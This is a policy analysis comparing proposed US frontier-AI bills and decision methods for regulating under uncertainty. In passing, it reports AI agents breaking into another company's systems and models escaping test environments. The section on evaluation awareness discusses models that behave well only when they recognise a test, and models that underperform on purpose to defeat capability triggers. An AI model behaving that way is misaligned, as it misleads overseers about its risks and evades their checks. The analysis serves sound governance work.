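| FRONTIER Act, July version | Introduced, under revision | Publish safety frameworks and risk reports, with outside checks on larger companies | The Commerce Secretary, if a catastrophe is imminent |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Introduced in July | Keep the ability to shut their systems down | The Homeland Security Department, after a serious incident |
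| Anthropic's draft | Leaked in October | Test models, publish safety plans and accept outside reviews | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request |
| Cantwell framework | Outline from October | Pass independent audits against federal standards before release | Release would depend on the audits |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Meet federal standards and admit government testers | The Commerce Secretary, if a model seems unacceptably dangerous |
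| MONITOR Act | Announced on 3 December | Get approval before release | The regulator, by withholding approval |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Introduced in September | Pause advanced development until a new agency exists | Superintelligence would be illegal |

The proposals differ most when nobody knows whether a model is dangerous. In that case, the July version of the FRONTIER Act lets the developer go ahead because the government has to show that the model is dangerous, while the MONITOR Act makes the developer wait for approval.

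### The FRONTIER Act and its benchmark

*Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) explains the July bill that Trahan, a Democrat, wrote with Jay Obernolte, a Republican. Every developer that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations would have to publish a risk report on it. Larger developers would also have to publish a safety framework and undergo a yearly audit. The largest would have to hire a licensed outside organisation to check continually whether they had achieved "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation".

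The bill defines an acceptable level as one at which a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. If a model would bring benefits of $50 billion and a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion (both figures are invented), the benefits outweigh the risk when the chance of a catastrophe is below 5%. If the model is four times as useful, the permitted chance rises to 20%. The benchmark is thus loosest for the most useful models, which may also be the most powerful. The company may also collect much of the benefit while strangers bear the risk. Two honest evaluators could disagree about whether the chance is 1% or 10%, and the definition includes no method for settling the disagreement.

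A poor assessment does not automatically ban a model. The outside organisation has to alert the Commerce Secretary only if it finds an imminent catastrophic risk, and it must do so within 72 hours. The Secretary can then suspend the model provisionally for 45 days or, after a written finding, for 90 days at a time, and has to justify the order if the developer asks for a hearing. A developer that defies an order can be fined up to $10 million a day. The smallest company in the top tier earns just over $5 billion a year, or about $14 million a day, so the maximum fine would be about 70% of its earnings. Most other violations carry fines of up to $1 million a day.

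*Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, calls it "a visibility bill at heart", with a strong emergency power attached. That seems right, since the bill would give the government more information but wouldn't set a federal safety standard. Trahan has since revised it. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that the new version would expand incident reporting and add audits of AI systems that help build their successors.

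The revision also changes what happens to state laws. The July bill would have barred states from imposing their own new duties on developers for transparency, audits and incident reporting. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that under Trahan's November summary, stronger state laws would survive. The trade group wants a single national standard, which developers would find cheaper to follow. But a weak federal law that overrode the states would also remove the threat of harsher rules, the kind of threat that helped persuade DuPont to support limits on CFCs.

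### A kill switch with a gap

The AI Kill Switch Act would require covered companies to keep the technical ability to shut down their systems. CSIS had concluded from the bills it studied up to June that this idea had lost support. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed in July that its agents had broken into Hugging Face.

Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) describes a gap in the bill, which might not have applied to the break-in that preceded it. The bill covers incidents outside structured testing and systems that a company offers to others, but the break-in began during a test of a model that OpenAI had not released.

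How much new technology the bill would force companies to develop depends on what counts as a shutdown. A company can already switch off a model on its own computers. It may be unable to stop copies that thieves have taken or that a model has made elsewhere, even though defying an emergency order could bring a fine of up to $20 million a day. The Homeland Security Department would have 90 days after enactment to write the rules. If those rules required a switch that works even when a model tries to avoid being shut down, companies would have to solve an open research problem.

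### Anthropic's draft and its high bar

Politico published a draft bill in October that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Developers would test their models, publish safety plans and let registered outside evaluators review them regularly. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), a summary from a law firm, the government could block a model only if three conditions were met:

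- The government can foresee that the model may soon cause over $1 billion of damage, or kill or seriously injure more than 50 people.
- The risk comes from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.
- The Commerce Department persuades a federal judge in Washington to halt the model.

Anthropic's draft would leave all other federal agencies with no power to suspend a model. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) argues that the draft is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and could make a dangerous model harder to stop than it is under existing law. The July FRONTIER Act also restricts other agencies by making the Commerce Secretary's order the only federal way to stop a model because of an imminent catastrophe. But the Secretary could act first and defend the order in court later, whereas under Anthropic's draft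 the model would stay in use until the government won in court.

Baker Botts notes that none of the incidents developers had disclosed caused harm on that scale. The power could still apply, because the draft refers to future risk. But a judge would have no earlier disaster to compare with, and much of the evidence would come from the company that wanted to keep its model running.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a stricter outline on 30 November. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* lists its main ideas. Developers would assess risks before training a model or using it internally, and would have to meet safety thresholds before going further. The government could block models that fail independent tests. Developers might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to build its successor. The outline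 moves a long way from disclosure towards proof of safety, but it is a blog post, whereas the October draft was written as legislation.

### Federal standards and licences

Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, released a framework on 7 October. MeriTalk reports that under it the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, would write standards for AI systems that could cause catastrophic harm. Before developers release a system, independent auditors would verify that it met the standards. The framework would force developers to invent new technology if the standards required a measured level of protection that no company has reached. If they instead described the industry's best current practices, the audits would spread those practices.

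*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) rates the SAFE AI Act as stronger than the two other bills it compares, the MONITOR Act and the revised FRONTIER Act. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before anyone used them, even internally. The government could also limit how fast a company's models improve and set a minimum level of human oversight, which would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. The bill has one Republican sponsor, Celeste Maloy of Utah.

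Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect only after 18 months, and Hashim and colleagues call this delay the bill's biggest problem. Eighteen months is short for a company that has to invent something, given that carmakers had about four years to meet the first limits of the 1970 Clean Air Act. But AI models may become much more capable during the lead time, whereas the exhaust of an ordinary car did not become more dangerous while carmakers worked on the catalytic converter. A safeguard designed for the models of 2026 might not work on those of 2028. The bill partly deals with this by giving the Commerce Secretary emergency powers almost immediately.

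### A ban on superintelligence

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to ban superintelligence permanently. According to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), their bill defines it by several criteria, including the ability to speed up AI research, enter secured systems without permission, and keep operating when a person tries to shut it down.

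Which models the ban covers depends on whether a model must meet only one of these criteria or all of them. If any one were enough, the ban might cover existing models. In November 2026 Anthropic told investors that it had reached its own threshold for a dramatic acceleration of research, and OpenAI's agents had already entered another company's systems. If a model had to meet all the criteria, a developer could argue that no model did.

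A permanent ban also gives companies little reason to invent ways of controlling superintelligence, because they could never sell the result. But Casar described the aim as a ban on AI "too powerful for humans to control". Under that wording, a developer could release a superintelligent system if it showed that people could control the system. This would be the most demanding technology-forcing standard among the proposals, and the reward for meeting it would be enormous.

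### What a bill needs to become law

Any of these bills would normally need 60 votes in the Senate, where Democrats will have 56. Trump opposes binding rules, and overriding a veto takes 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House, as Wiblin notes in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*. Democrats have at least 259 House seats by Lau and colleagues' count, so an override would need 11 Republicans in the Senate and up to 31 in the House. Wiblin thinks milder measures, such as incident reporting and perhaps kill switches, could attract that many.

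The White House prefers voluntary action. Its new Super Intelligence Force has told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December, following the accord their chief executives signed in September. Outside audits may become normal before Congress requires them, but companies could drop them without breaking a law.

### The case for requiring proof first

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, bases his case on what AI companies tell governments, which is that if the companies succeed in building superintelligence, there is a good chance that human life ends. He told AP that this was "comparable to playing Russian roulette". Amodei has put the chance of AI going "really, really badly" at 1 in 4, which is higher than the 1 in 6 risk from a revolver with one bullet. Both the estimate and the comparison are loose, and a very bad outcome need not mean extinction.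 Still, a company that publishes such an estimate can hardly insist that the government prove the danger before acting.

Russell has long argued that AI developers should have to demonstrate safety in advance, as the makers of medicines and nuclear power stations do. If developers reply that nobody knows how to do this, Russell considers that a reason to wait. In September 2026, OpenAI called for compulsory national rules and made a proposal on safety cases. A safety case puts the burden of proof on the developer only if a regulator has the power and expertise to reject it.

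Representative Pramila Jayapal would go further with a system modelled on bank licensing. High-risk AI systems would have to be shown to be safe in isolated government testing facilities, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). Her proposal would also split companies that own both AI systems and the infrastructure behind them, which has less to do with model safety.

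Requiring approval also changes a company's reasons to invest. Take the earlier condition, p(qL − c) > R, with invented sums in millions of dollars. A new model would earn 5,000, and the company can spend 500 on research that has a 20% chance of producing an adequate safeguard, which would then cost 200 to install. The company invests if

0.2 × (5,000q − 200) > 500

so q, the chance that the government keeps an unsafe model off the market, has to be above 0.54. If the government has to prove an imminent catastrophe, the company might put q at 0.1 and do no research. If the company needs approval, it might put q at 0.8 and invest. The regulator doesn't have to find evidence, win a lawsuit or shut down a service that millions of people already use.

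### If nobody can meet the standard

This incentive is also fragile. In the calculation, the company stops investing if it thinks there is an even chance that the regulator will waive the standard (q = 0.5). A waiver becomes likely if every developer fails to meet the standard. No developer can yet give quantified assurances about how its models will behave, so a regulator that required them would have to choose between blocking all new frontier models and accepting weaker evidence. American carmakers won several delays even though they had much better prospects of complying, and New York's legislators gave up their bar on deployment before the RAISE Act was signed.

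The regulator could lower the risk of a waiver by starting with a few dangers for which tests exist. For example, it could ask for strong evidence that a model won't help a novice make a biological weapon before it asks for proof that the model shares human values. The standard could still go beyond current safeguards, but companies would know what would satisfy it.

Developers might also move their work abroad. This objection is stronger against a rule on training than against a rule on release. A country can ban the sale of unapproved models in its market wherever they were trained, just as it can refuse imported cars that fail an exhaust test, but it can't easily stop a company from training a model in another country. Amodei rejects a halt to AI development partly because he fears that authoritarian states would get ahead.

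That fear deserves weight, but the answer depends partly on the same government's other policies. Lau and colleagues report that the Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 advanced chips to Chinese buyers by May 2026, although none had shipped by then. Wiblin thinks China may already be able to steal the weights of American models. America would lose less of its lead under a strict rule at home if foreign developers had fewer chips and couldn't copy its models. Requiring proof of adequate security before training might therefore answer the objection better than checking the finished model later.

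### Principles first, rules later

*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) favours starting with broad principles. A principle might require developers to keep their systems safe and secure, while a rule might require them to test for dangerous abilities by a particular method. Rules are easier to enforce and specify exactly what companies must do, but they can become outdated quickly and encourage box-ticking. Principles adapt better when a regulator doesn't yet know which behaviour would reduce the risk.

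They recommend that governments require developers to follow high-level principles, have regulators closely supervise how developers do so, and urgently build up regulators' expertise. The approach should probably become more rule-based over time. Their advice assumes that the risks are poorly understood and changing fast, that many safety practices are still new, and that developers are best placed to improve those practices.

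The last assumption is the most doubtful. Suppliers held more patents on car exhaust controls than carmakers did, and equipment makers did much of the work on scrubbers. But outsiders can't study an AI model's weights unless the developer gives them access. A rule that gave independent researchers access could make the assumption less true, and might produce more invention than a rule that leaves the work to developers.

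California's recent history gives this approach some support. Fourteen months after SB 53 became law, Newsom released recommendations for much stronger rules, in an announcement carried by Random Lengths News as *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). Under these, the state would set minimum standards, require independent testing during training and deployment, order emergency shutdowns and limit AI systems that design their own successors. Newsom had also recently signed laws that create a framework for independent verification and a registry of AI auditors.

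These are still recommendations, and disclosure may have had little to do with them. The announcement cites dozens of incidents in which models escaped their test environments. If the state acted because of incidents rather than safety frameworks, the disclosure law helped mainly by having officials and definitions in place when alarm grew. That is useful, but it means the next stage depends on something going wrong. SB 53 set no date for its requirements to tighten automatically, so companies had no reason in 2025 to start preparing for the rules of 2027.

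### Better reports and no better safeguards

A disclosure law can also reward vague promises over ambitious ones. Suppose a law fines a company $1 million for breaking its own published framework. A developer that promises to block 99% of attempts to misuse its model, and has a 40% chance of falling short, has an expected fine of $400,000. A developer that promises to "take appropriate measures" expects no fine. A lawyer would therefore advise the first developer to adopt the second's vaguer promise.

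Publishing a framework lets customers, journalists and rivals compare companies, lets employees point out broken promises, and helps a regulator learn what is possible without relying on one company's account. The EPA's hearings on catalytic converters did something similar. But an outsider can compare two frameworks only if they report the same measurements. A legislator who wants to start gently could make every developer publish its result on one standard test, such as the share of expert attacks that get past its safeguards. Companies would then have a figure to improve as well as a report, and the state could later set a limit on that figure.

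Close supervision would also help, and Schuett and colleagues consider it essential. A law that requires companies to submit safety frameworks but funds nobody to read and challenge them leaves out the harder part of their proposal. Illinois' yearly audits provide some of that supervision, but an auditor who checks only whether a company followed its own framework may approve a weak one.

### Paying for safety

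The legal scholar Yonathan Arbel favours rewarding developers for safety, whereas the other approaches punish them for a lack of it. Rewards can make a difficult project worthwhile when a penalty can't, and a government might offer them as tax credits, research grants, prizes or a promise to buy AI systems that meet a high standard.

With a prize of W, the investment condition becomes

p(qL + W − c) > R

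In the earlier example of a distant target (p = 0.1, L = 1,000, c = 200 and R = 100), the firm would not invest even if enforcement were certain. With a prize, it can invest even when enforcement is less likely. If the chance of enforcement is 50%, qL is 500 and a prize of just over 700 is enough. A grant that pays a little over 70 of the 100 in research costs would have the same effect. The public pays about 70 on average either way, because the prize has only a 10% chance of being won.

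The choice between a prize and a grant depends on what the government can judge. A prize requires a good test of success, which AI often lacks, but it doesn't matter who wins or how. Universities and small companies could compete if they had access to the models. A grant requires officials who can recognise promising research, and the public pays even if the research fails. Either one avoids the ratchet effect as long as the government doesn't follow a success with a tougher rule. California's electric car credits worked partly this way for Tesla.

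A developer can turn down a reward. If releasing an unsafe model a month early is worth $1 billion, a $100 million prize won't delay the release. The public may also pay rich companies for research they would have done anyway. Rewards are therefore best used to encourage the invention of safeguards that developers can't yet build or test. They are a poor way to stop developers from releasing a model without safeguards.

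## Choosing between the two when the probabilities are unknown

The choice between a strict early standard and a staged commitment depends partly on how likely advanced AI is to be dangerous and how soon anyone could invent adequate safeguards. Experts disagree too widely to settle either question. Legislators can still compare how bad each mistake would be, and several methods for doing so don't require agreed probabilities.

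### The smallest possible regret

Regret is the difference between the loss under the chosen policy and the loss under the best policy in hindsight. Under the minimax regret rule, a regulator works out the largest regret each policy could cause and picks the policy whose largest regret is smallest.

The losses below are illustrative and are on a single scale that covers harm from AI, compliance costs and the benefits lost through delay.

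| What turns out to be true | Early standard | Fixed schedule | Triggered rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| The risk is small | 30 | 5 | 10 |
| The risk is serious and safeguards come quickly | 20 | 60 | 35 |
| The risk is serious and safeguards do not come quickly | 50 | 100 | 65 |

If the risk is small, the schedule is best with a loss of 5, so the early standard has a regret of 25 and the triggered rule has a regret of 5. The same subtraction in the other rows gives:

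| What turns out to be true | Early standard | Fixed schedule | Triggered rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| The risk is small | 25 | 0 | 5 |
| The risk is serious and safeguards come quickly | 0 | 40 | 15 |
| The risk is serious and safeguards do not come quickly | 0 | 50 | 15 |
| Largest regret | 25 | 50 | 15 |

The triggered rule isn't the best policy in any row, but it wins because it is never far from the best. Minimax regret tends to favour such compromises.

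This result assumes that every rule works as written. Suppose instead that the risk is serious, safeguards are slow, and one of the rules fails:

| What goes wrong | Early standard | Fixed schedule | Triggered rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 25 | 50 | 15 |
| The trigger fails, so that rule's loss is 95 instead of 65 | 25 | 50 | 45 |
| The government waives the early standard, so its loss is 100 instead of 50 | 35 | 40 | 15 |

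If the trigger fails, the early standard has the smallest maximum regret. The triggered rule's loss only has to rise from 65 to 75 for the two to tie, so a trigger that works late could change the choice. If the government waives the early standard, the triggered rule is clearly better. The choice therefore depends on whether the trigger is more likely to fail than the government is to waive the early standard. Both failures are realistic, since Anthropic found its own capability thresholds hard to judge and American regulators repeatedly delayed the car exhaust limits.

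Minimax regret can produce odd results. If the trigger fails and the government would also have waived the early standard, the triggered rule again has the smallest maximum regret, at 15. Every policy is then about equally disastrous in the worst case, so the worst case hardly affects the comparison. A regulator who only wanted to avoid the largest loss would choose the early standard, whose worst result in the first table is 50.

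The ranking also depends on which policies the regulator considers. Suppose somebody proposes a temporary ban on new models, with losses of 80, 40 and 35. The lowest loss when the risk is serious and safeguards are slow is now 35 instead of 50, so the triggered rule's regret there rises to 30. The early standard's largest regret is still 25, so it now ranks first. The ban's largest regret is 75, so nobody using this method would choose it, but proposing it has changed the choice between the other policies. A regulator should therefore settle the list of serious options before calculating regrets.

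### Stress tests instead of forecasts

Robust decision making uses computers to test a policy against a great many possible futures. Lempert (2019), in *Robust Decision Making (RDM)*, describes the aim as better decisions, not better predictions. According to *Adapt or Perish*, a review of planning methods, analysts run a policy through many scenarios to find the combinations of conditions that make it fail. They revise the policy for those conditions and test it again. Finally, they compare policies over the range of probabilities that those conditions might have.

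Suppose, for example, that a triggered rule gives a developer 12 months between the day its model crosses a threshold and the first serious harm. Testers may notice the crossing immediately, after 3 months or after 6, and the safeguard may then take 3, 6, 9 or 12 months to build. The rule fails in three of the 12 combinations, those where detection and building together take more than 12 months. If the regulator lowers the threshold so that models cross it 3 months earlier, only the slowest combination fails.

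The three failures among the 12 combinations show that slow detection is most dangerous when invention is also slow. A regulator could respond by lowering the threshold, or by requiring developers to start work on the safeguard before any model reaches the threshold. The three failures do not imply a 25% chance of failure, because nobody knows how likely each combination is.

The comparison of probabilities can be done by hand for the losses in the first table. If the risk is small, the triggered rule beats the early standard by 20. If the risk is serious, it loses by 15. The triggered rule therefore has the lower average loss when the chance that the risk is small, a, satisfies

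20a > 15(1 − a)

which means a has to be above about 0.43. The fixed schedule beats both only if a is above roughly 0.83 to 0.88, depending on how likely quick safeguards are. Two legislators who put a at 0.5 and 0.8 can agree on the triggered rule without settling their disagreement. Someone who thinks there is a 70% chance that the risk is serious should prefer the early standard.

*Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, by Lempert, Popper and Bankes, notes that robust decision making often produces adaptive strategies. The method therefore tends to lead to staged commitments, though not always mild ones. If a policy keeps failing because research started too late, the remedy is a strict duty at the start.

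*The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) applies this reasoning to AI developers. Policies that rest on a forecast tend to end in overconfidence, or in deadlock because people can't agree on the forecast. Mengesha proposes a public registry in which developers, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and government agencies would state in advance what they would do in particular emergencies. A company might post a bond and lose it if its declared trigger was met and it failed to act.

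The bond would make a trigger more likely to work, but only if someone other than the company decided whether the trigger had been met. It would not settle where to put the threshold. Mengesha points out that false alarms create pressure to relax a rule, while missed alarms let harm build up. He also cites experiments in which players had to pay jointly to avoid a climate catastrophe. Cooperation collapsed when the players did not know where the dangerous threshold lay, even though they understood the stakes and preferred to cooperate.

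### Planning when to switch

Adaptive pathways is a method for planning a sequence of policies, described in *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways* (Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues, 2013). *Dynamic Adaptive Policy Pathways (DAPP)* (Haasnoot, Warren and Kwakkel, 2019) explains that any measure may eventually stop meeting its goal as conditions change, and calls this an adaptation tipping point. Planners draw the possible routes from one measure to the next, much like a map of metro lines, and choose signals for when to switch.

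Suppose a sea wall works until the sea has risen 50 centimetres, the sea rises 1 centimetre a year, and a replacement takes 20 years to build. The city has to start building by the time the rise reaches 30 centimetres. If it waits for the wall to fail, it will spend 20 years without protection. The signal has to precede the tipping point by at least the lead time of the next measure.

For AI, the first measure might be filters that block dangerous answers, then access for approved customers only, then keeping the model off the market. The regulator would switch from the filters to the next measure when expert attackers got past them too often. This is a staged commitment, but it requires officials to prepare the later measures before they need them. Haasnoot said in a talk reported in *Using an adaptation pathways approach to explore the solution space* (Maven's Notebook, 2024) that the approach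 is no "silver bullet" and suits problems with large uncertainty and long-term effects. It also needs a usable next measure. If nobody has invented one, the map ends at a tipping point, and a technology-forcing standard is one way to extend it.

### Costs and harms that nobody can undo

Pindyck (1998), in *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy*, shows that the chance to learn more before spending money that can't be recovered favours waiting, while the risk of permanent harm favours acting now. For example, a power company can't recover the cost of a scrubber if sulphur proves harmless, and later action can't bring back a species that died out during the delay. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, made the argument about permanent damage in 1974.

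In a simplified case, protection costs K, and the truth about the hazard will be known in a year. If the hazard is real, waiting causes permanent damage of D during that year. Acting now costs K for certain. Waiting costs K + D if the hazard is real and nothing if it isn't. If p is the probability that the hazard is real, acting now is cheaper when

p > K / (K + D)

With K = 90, p has to be above 0.75 if D = 30, but only above 0.1 if D = 810. A regulator who can't estimate p precisely may still know that it is above 0.1.

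Pindyck's first model deals with harm that keeps fluctuating, so that uncertainty never disappears. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis would have the government act once the harm reaches a certain level. In the model, it should wait until the harm is γ/(γ − 1) times as high, where γ is the positive solution of

½σ²γ(γ − 1) + αγ − r = 0

Here σ is how much the harm fluctuates, α is its average growth rate and r is the discount rate. If σ is 20% a year, α is zero and r is 4%, γ is 2, so the government should wait for twice the usual level of harm. This result assumes that the policy is permanent, that none of its cost can be recovered, and that the harm is proportional to the amount of pollution, which would not be true of a sudden catastrophe.

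Both kinds of permanent loss arise with AI. Nobody can recall every copy of a model's weights after a developer publishes them, and a company that closes a product to meet an unnecessary rule may never recover its customers. Regulators may learn more about the hazard by waiting, but they won't learn whether a safeguard is possible unless somebody tries to build one. Research usually costs far less than shutting down a product, so there is less reason to delay research than to delay restrictions on products. A government could require or fund the research now and postpone the more expensive duties.

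### Adopting a risky technology slowly

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) model an economy that can switch to a better but possibly disastrous technology one sector at a time. After a disaster, some sectors cannot switch back. A disaster seems less likely with each year that passes without one, so adoption should start slowly and then speed up.

In their example, there is a 20% chance that the technology will cause a disaster, which would take an average of 20 years to arrive. After t quiet years, the remaining chance is

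0.2e^(−0.05t) / (0.8 + 0.2e^(−0.05t))

or about 8% after 20 years and 3% after 40. Half of the sectors using the technology would be stuck with it after a disaster, and damage would range from one to five times a sector's output. If the new technology improves by 2.6% a year, compared with 2% for the old one, full adoption should take about 40 years. If it improves by 3.8% a year, full adoption should take almost 60.

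In the model, a faster-improving technology should be adopted more slowly, because a more capable technology does more damage when it goes wrong and a short delay matters less when the eventual benefits are very large. This result holds only where the potential damage is large, and is reversed in sectors where it is small.

Acemoglu and Lensman suggest keeping the technology out of the most dangerous sectors until the chance of a disaster has fallen far enough, because companies in their model bear only part of the damage and so adopt too early. This policy starts with a ban and loosens as evidence of safety arrives, whereas most staged pollution policies tighten over time.

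The paper stresses how uncertain its figures are, so the 40 and 60 years are only illustrations. It assumes that people learn about the danger equally fast however widely they use the technology. It also leaves out ways of preventing misuse, though it says effective ones could make faster adoption the better choice. This is a reason to force the invention of safeguards, since a good one could make decades of caution unnecessary.

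*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) considers learning both by waiting and by using the technology. It studies a company that may know more than the regulator and gain more from taking risks than society does. The regulator gets the best guaranteed result by limiting how far the company can scale up in each period and adjusting that limit as information arrives. The guarantee holds whatever the company privately learns and however strongly it favours risk. Their earlier paper, *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024), considered only learning by use and arrived at a fixed tax on risky research with a hard limit on experiments.

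The speed limit is also the only one of these robust policies that the regulator would always want to keep. In Kleit's model of enforcement, a government may want to grant relief when firms miss a target. But the speed limit at each date is the one the regulator would choose then anyway, so the regulator never has to carry out a threat it would rather drop.

That is an advantage over a distant standard, but the proof assumes that nobody can exceed the limit. It also assumes that the company and regulator start with the same probability that the technology is harmful, so the result removes only some of the uncertainty. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open where the limit should be and how to monitor it. In June 2026, the month before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, they wrote that the 2023 call to pause large AI experiments looked premature in hindsight because more powerful systems had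 not caused significant harm.

### No agreed meter for AI safety

A gram of a given exhaust pollutant did roughly as much harm in 1981 as in 1971, but a regulator has no such unit for AI. Suppose a law allows a model to give dangerous advice in no more than 1 of every 10,000 attempts. To be 95% confident that a model meets that limit, testers need about 30,000 attempts without a single failure, because

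0.9999^30,000 ≈ 0.05

Even then, the result covers only attempts like those in the test, while real attackers look for weaknesses and share the methods that work. Mengesha cites research showing that even sophisticated tests of ability miss how risks develop in real use, especially when attackers adapt. The limit on failures also protects less as models improve, because a failure by a model that can guide an expert may do much more harm than a failure by one that repeats a textbook.

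Uncertainty weakens both approaches, but it weakens a triggered rule more. An early standard needs a test of whether the safeguards work, while a triggered rule also needs a test of when the model has become dangerous. Replacing the trigger with a fixed date removes the need for the second test, but the rule may then bind companies long before or after the danger appears.

### Models that recognise a test

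Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell that somebody is testing it. Engine controls behaved differently in the laboratory only because their makers programmed them to, but an AI model could learn during training to behave differently when tested, without anyone intending it.

If a model behaves badly in a share b of real situations, and recognises a share v of tests and behaves well in those, testers will see bad behaviour in only

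b(1 − v)

of their tests. A model that misbehaves 5% of the time and recognises 90% of tests will show a failure rate of 0.5%. It would pass a limit of 1% while misbehaving five times as often as the law allows. More tests of the same kind would only measure the wrong figure more precisely.

A model might also perform badly on purpose in a test of dangerous abilities, which would stop a trigger from working. In the regret example, this failure raises the triggered rule's loss from 65 to 95. An early standard wouldn't depend on detecting the ability, but a model that recognises tests could still make weak safeguards look adequate.

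Testers could copy situations from real use, check the model's internal workings for signs that it has recognized a test, and keep monitoring it after release. None of these methods is complete. Realistic tests may still contain clues that they are tests, and monitoring may find a dangerous ability only after someone has used it. Regulators should therefore set triggers below the level they fear and avoid relying on a single test. A lower trigger will produce more false alarms, but in the regret example the triggered rule costs only 5 more than the best policy if the risk turns out to be small.

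### A hazard that grows before the deadline

The hazard from AI, unlike that from car exhaust, may grow while developers prepare for a deadline. If the length of task that an AI system can complete doubles every four months, it multiplies by 2³ = 8 in one year and by 2¹² = 4,096 in four years, roughly the time carmakers had. A system that began with one-hour tasks could then complete tasks that take about two years of work.

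A system's danger does not rise in exact proportion to the length of the tasks it can complete, and the projected growth in task length depends heavily on the doubling time. If task length doubled every seven months, it would grow about 116-fold over four years. Even that much growth could make an early safeguard obsolete.

Rapid growth in AI abilities also means that a trigger should go off earlier. The city with the sea wall could act when the water reached 60% of the dangerous level. But if AI abilities double every four months and a safeguard takes a year to build, developers have to start building it when abilities are at one eighth of the dangerous level. If it takes two years, they have to start at one sixty-fourth, when the model may look harmless and a strict duty absurd. This favours starting research early, even under a rule that delays its main restrictions.

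A speed limit would help here because it slows the hazard while research continues. If a regulator could hold growth to one doubling a year, task length would grow 8-fold over three years, compared with 512-fold at one doubling every four months. The regulator would still need to limit something it could measure and control, such as computing power, and developers could get around that limit by finding more efficient methods.

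AI may also speed up safety research. Suppose a safeguard needs eight years of work at today's pace, and AI doubles researchers' output each year. They would complete one year's worth in the first year, two in the second and four in the third, and finish soon after the start of the fourth. A developer could reasonably argue that a regulator should wait for AI research tools before demanding a very difficult safeguard.

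But the same tools speed up the work of making models more capable. Safety researchers gain relative to the hazard only if AI helps them more than it helps the researchers doing that work. That may be true for work with a clear score, such as Anthropic's automated search for weaknesses in its filters. It is less likely for alignment, where researchers can't easily tell whether an AI system's answer is right. Faster research also doesn't speed up courts, legislatures or the construction of secure data centres.

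### Keeping regulatory options open

Winter and Bullock (2026) argue in *Radical Optionality* that governments should avoid heavy rules for now and prepare to regulate competently later. They think AI as important as the industrial revolution may arrive within ten years, that its risks are profoundly uncertain, and that some oversight will be necessary. Governments can't wait until the need is obvious, because hiring experts, setting up secure testing and writing flexible legal powers take years.

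They want governments to collect reports from developers, protect whistleblowers, test models and help secure their weights. They would spend almost without limit on these measures, because even a 5% chance of a useful effect would justify the cost if the stakes are that high. They also support if-then rules and definitions that an agency can update.

Their evidence against detailed early rules is persuasive. A 1992 American law on home taping became mostly obsolete when personal computers spread. California's SB 1047 would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Within months, the Chinese company DeepSeek reported spending less than $6 million on the final training run of the base model behind its leading system. These examples are evidence against fixing the wrong method or definition, but weaker evidence against setting a required result, such as a maximum success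 rate for attackers.

Critics may worry that officials with more power will use it too readily. Winter and Bullock reply that elected politicians should oversee these officials, and that collecting information and hiring experts are hard to abuse. Because of the danger of government abuse, they don't propose a large expansion of emergency powers. But an agency that detects a dangerous model and has no power to stop it will have to ask the legislature for a new law, perhaps with only weeks to act. A narrow power to stop such models, with quick review by a court, would let the agency act while limiting the scope for abuse.

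Bullock (2026) published a shorter version of the argument in July. One reader commented in AI Frontiers that the harder problem, which Bullock had also raised, is deciding when to use the option. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* also recommends building the capacity to respond, but includes the capacity to act early and on a growing scale. A government that prepares well can still fail if it keeps finding reasons to wait for more information.

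The strategy may also leave the government with no safeguard to require. As in the earlier investment examples, a company that sees little chance of officials ever using their new powers will do no research, however expert those officials are.

Winter and Bullock's argument about cost suggests a case for grants and prizes to develop safeguards. If a small chance of success justifies spending heavily on officials and tests, it also justifies funding the safeguards those officials may one day need. The government would then have feasible safeguards to require.
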